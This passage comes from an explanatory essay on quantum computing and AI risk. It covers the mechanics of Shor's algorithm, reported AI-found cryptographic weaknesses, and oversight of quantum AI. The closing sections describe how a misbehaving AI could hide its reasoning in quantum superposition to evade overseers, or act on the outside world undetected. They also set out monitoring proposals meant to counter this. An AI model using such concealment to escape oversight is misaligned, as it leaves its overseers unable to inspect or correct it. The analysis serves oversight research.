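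This problem is real but limited, because investigators could keep the circuit, its inputs and every measurement result, then run the circuit again as often as they liked. The new runs would show how likely each output was, but nobody could make them repeat the original run's random measurement results. A classical model often chooses its outputs at random too, but its random numbers usually come from a program that can generate the same numbers again if investigators have the right records.

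### Faster training

Faster training could cause harm by making AI more capable before people know how to control it. This risk requires both AI and a quantum computer, and neither the record of quantum hardware nor the forecasts provide much evidence for it.

Sevilla and Moreno worry that if a large speedup did arrive, developers would use it to run crude search methods that are currently too slow. The resulting systems might be harder to understand than more carefully designed ones.

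### Breaking encryption

Breaking encryption with Shor's algorithm requires a quantum computer but no AI. The algorithm threatens RSA, a widely used encryption system. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding a period. To factor 15, for example, we can pick another number, such as 7, and divide its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, with a period of 4. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the prime factors of 15 are 3 and 5.

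Finding the period is the hard part for a large N, and it is the only part that needs a quantum computer. In the small example, finding the period takes four steps.

1. The computer puts one group of qubits into an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15.
2. It calculates the remainder for every exponent and writes it into a second group of qubits.
3. It measures the second group. If the result is 7, only the exponents 1, 5, 9 and 13 remain in the first group.
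4. It applies a quantum Fourier transform to the first group. The contributions cancel everywhere except at multiples of 16/4, so a measurement returns 0, 4, 8 or 12.

A result of 4 gives the fraction 4/16 = 1/4, and 12 gives 3/4. In both cases the denominator, 4, is the period. If the result is 0 or 8, the denominator is not the period, and the user runs the algorithm again.

This differs from the "brute force" that Wadhwa and Kop describe, in which a quantum computer tries combinations until one works. The standard quantum attack on AES, a cipher without such a periodic structure, is Grover's search. With a 128-bit key, that would take about 1.4 × 10^19 checks, or 460,000 years at a million checks a second.

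Current quantum computers are still far from being able to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key, though AI may help engineers reach that point sooner. But some data sent today is already at risk. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can decrypt it later.

In 2026, AI also began to find weaknesses in cryptography without a quantum computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack worked on a challenge version of HAWK and did not affect any system in use. The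 model also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, though that attack is still impractical.

In a result from late November, an internal Claude model running on classical hardware found a new quantum algorithm for attacking the type of mathematical problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the "post-quantum" standards meant to replace systems like RSA. Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

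Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the standards' lowest security level. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers explains that if the standards were scaled up, the computation needed for the new attack would grow much more slowly than people had believed possible. But at the sizes in use today, older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

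Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources.

The discoveries announced in December are more serious, because they affect cryptography that people already use. On December 2, the NSA cited them alongside the quantum threat when it urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. Otto (2026) reported the same day, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, that officials saw no immediate threat.

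Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. They have not published their methods. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and cryptocurrency wallets.

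Shor's algorithm can break elliptic curve cryptography on a large enough quantum computer. A new weakness in elliptic curve cryptography therefore matters most if ordinary computers can exploit it, or if it greatly reduces the resources the quantum attack needs. The post-quantum standards protect against both threats because they use different mathematics, which does not have these weaknesses.

### Simulating chemistry

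A quantum computer is more likely to offer a real advantage in chemistry than in AI, because molecules follow quantum laws. Simulating them doesn't require AI, but AI could extend the simulations. A study by He describes how a quantum computer could produce accurate data for training AI models of chemical systems, which might then speed up the search for drugs and materials. The same tools might help someone design a harmful substance. For this reason, the study says that molecular modelling and the life sciences deserve attention from security experts, but it describes no case of harm.

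The hardware for this route doesn't exist yet either. Proctor and colleagues estimate that calculating one energy level of the molecule FeMoco would take even more operations than breaking a 2,048-bit key. Chemists also developed the first nerve agents in the 1930s without computers, so a lack of precise simulations doesn't prevent people from developing chemical weapons. Someone who designed a new substance would still have to make it.

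Sevilla and Moreno mention that quantum simulations might indirectly make classical AI more capable by leading to better materials for ordinary chips.

### Models that are harder to inspect

Engineers can stop a classical neural network after any layer and record every number in it. They may not understand the numbers, but they can study them for as long as they like. The no-cloning theorem and the effects of measurement prevent them from recording the full state of a large quantum circuit in the same way.

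Sevilla and Moreno point out that this would also give a misbehaving system an excuse. Overseers would be suspicious if a classical AI system encrypted its reasoning for no good reason, but a quantum system that kept information in a superposition could be either hiding something or using the quantum computer as intended. A classical system could still hide its plans with ordinary encryption, though Sevilla and Moreno cite early work suggesting quantum methods may hide information much better.

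To help overseers, Sevilla and Moreno suggest adding a qubit that turns to 1 in any branch of the superposition where the system does something forbidden. If the probability of finding that qubit in state 1 is one in a million, overseers would need about a million ordinary runs to see this once. Amplitude estimation, a method related to Grover's search, could detect it with on the order of a thousand uses of the circuit. But someone would first have to define the forbidden behaviour precisely enough to build it into a circuit, which is also difficult for classical AI. Classical shadows of the state could also help.

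Sevilla and Moreno argue that running an AI system on a quantum computer would not by itself confine it, even though contact with the outside world disturbs the computer's state. The system could let part of that state collapse and use that part to affect the outside world. Overseers could not reliably detect this by measuring the qubits, because they could not tell whether the state had collapsed earlier or only when they measured it.

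All of this requires an AI system that does important parts of its reasoning on a quantum computer too large to simulate, and no such system exists. The quantum circuits in today's hybrid language models are small enough that an inspector can simulate them and examine them much like any other layer.

The first AI agents to use large quantum computers may well be classical programs that send calculations to them. Overseers could then log every request and result as ordinary data, though they couldn't see the steps in between. Futurium proposes an emergency stop that would force an agent's quantum processor into a classical state. For an agent of this kind, measuring all the qubits would do this, but the classical program would keep running.
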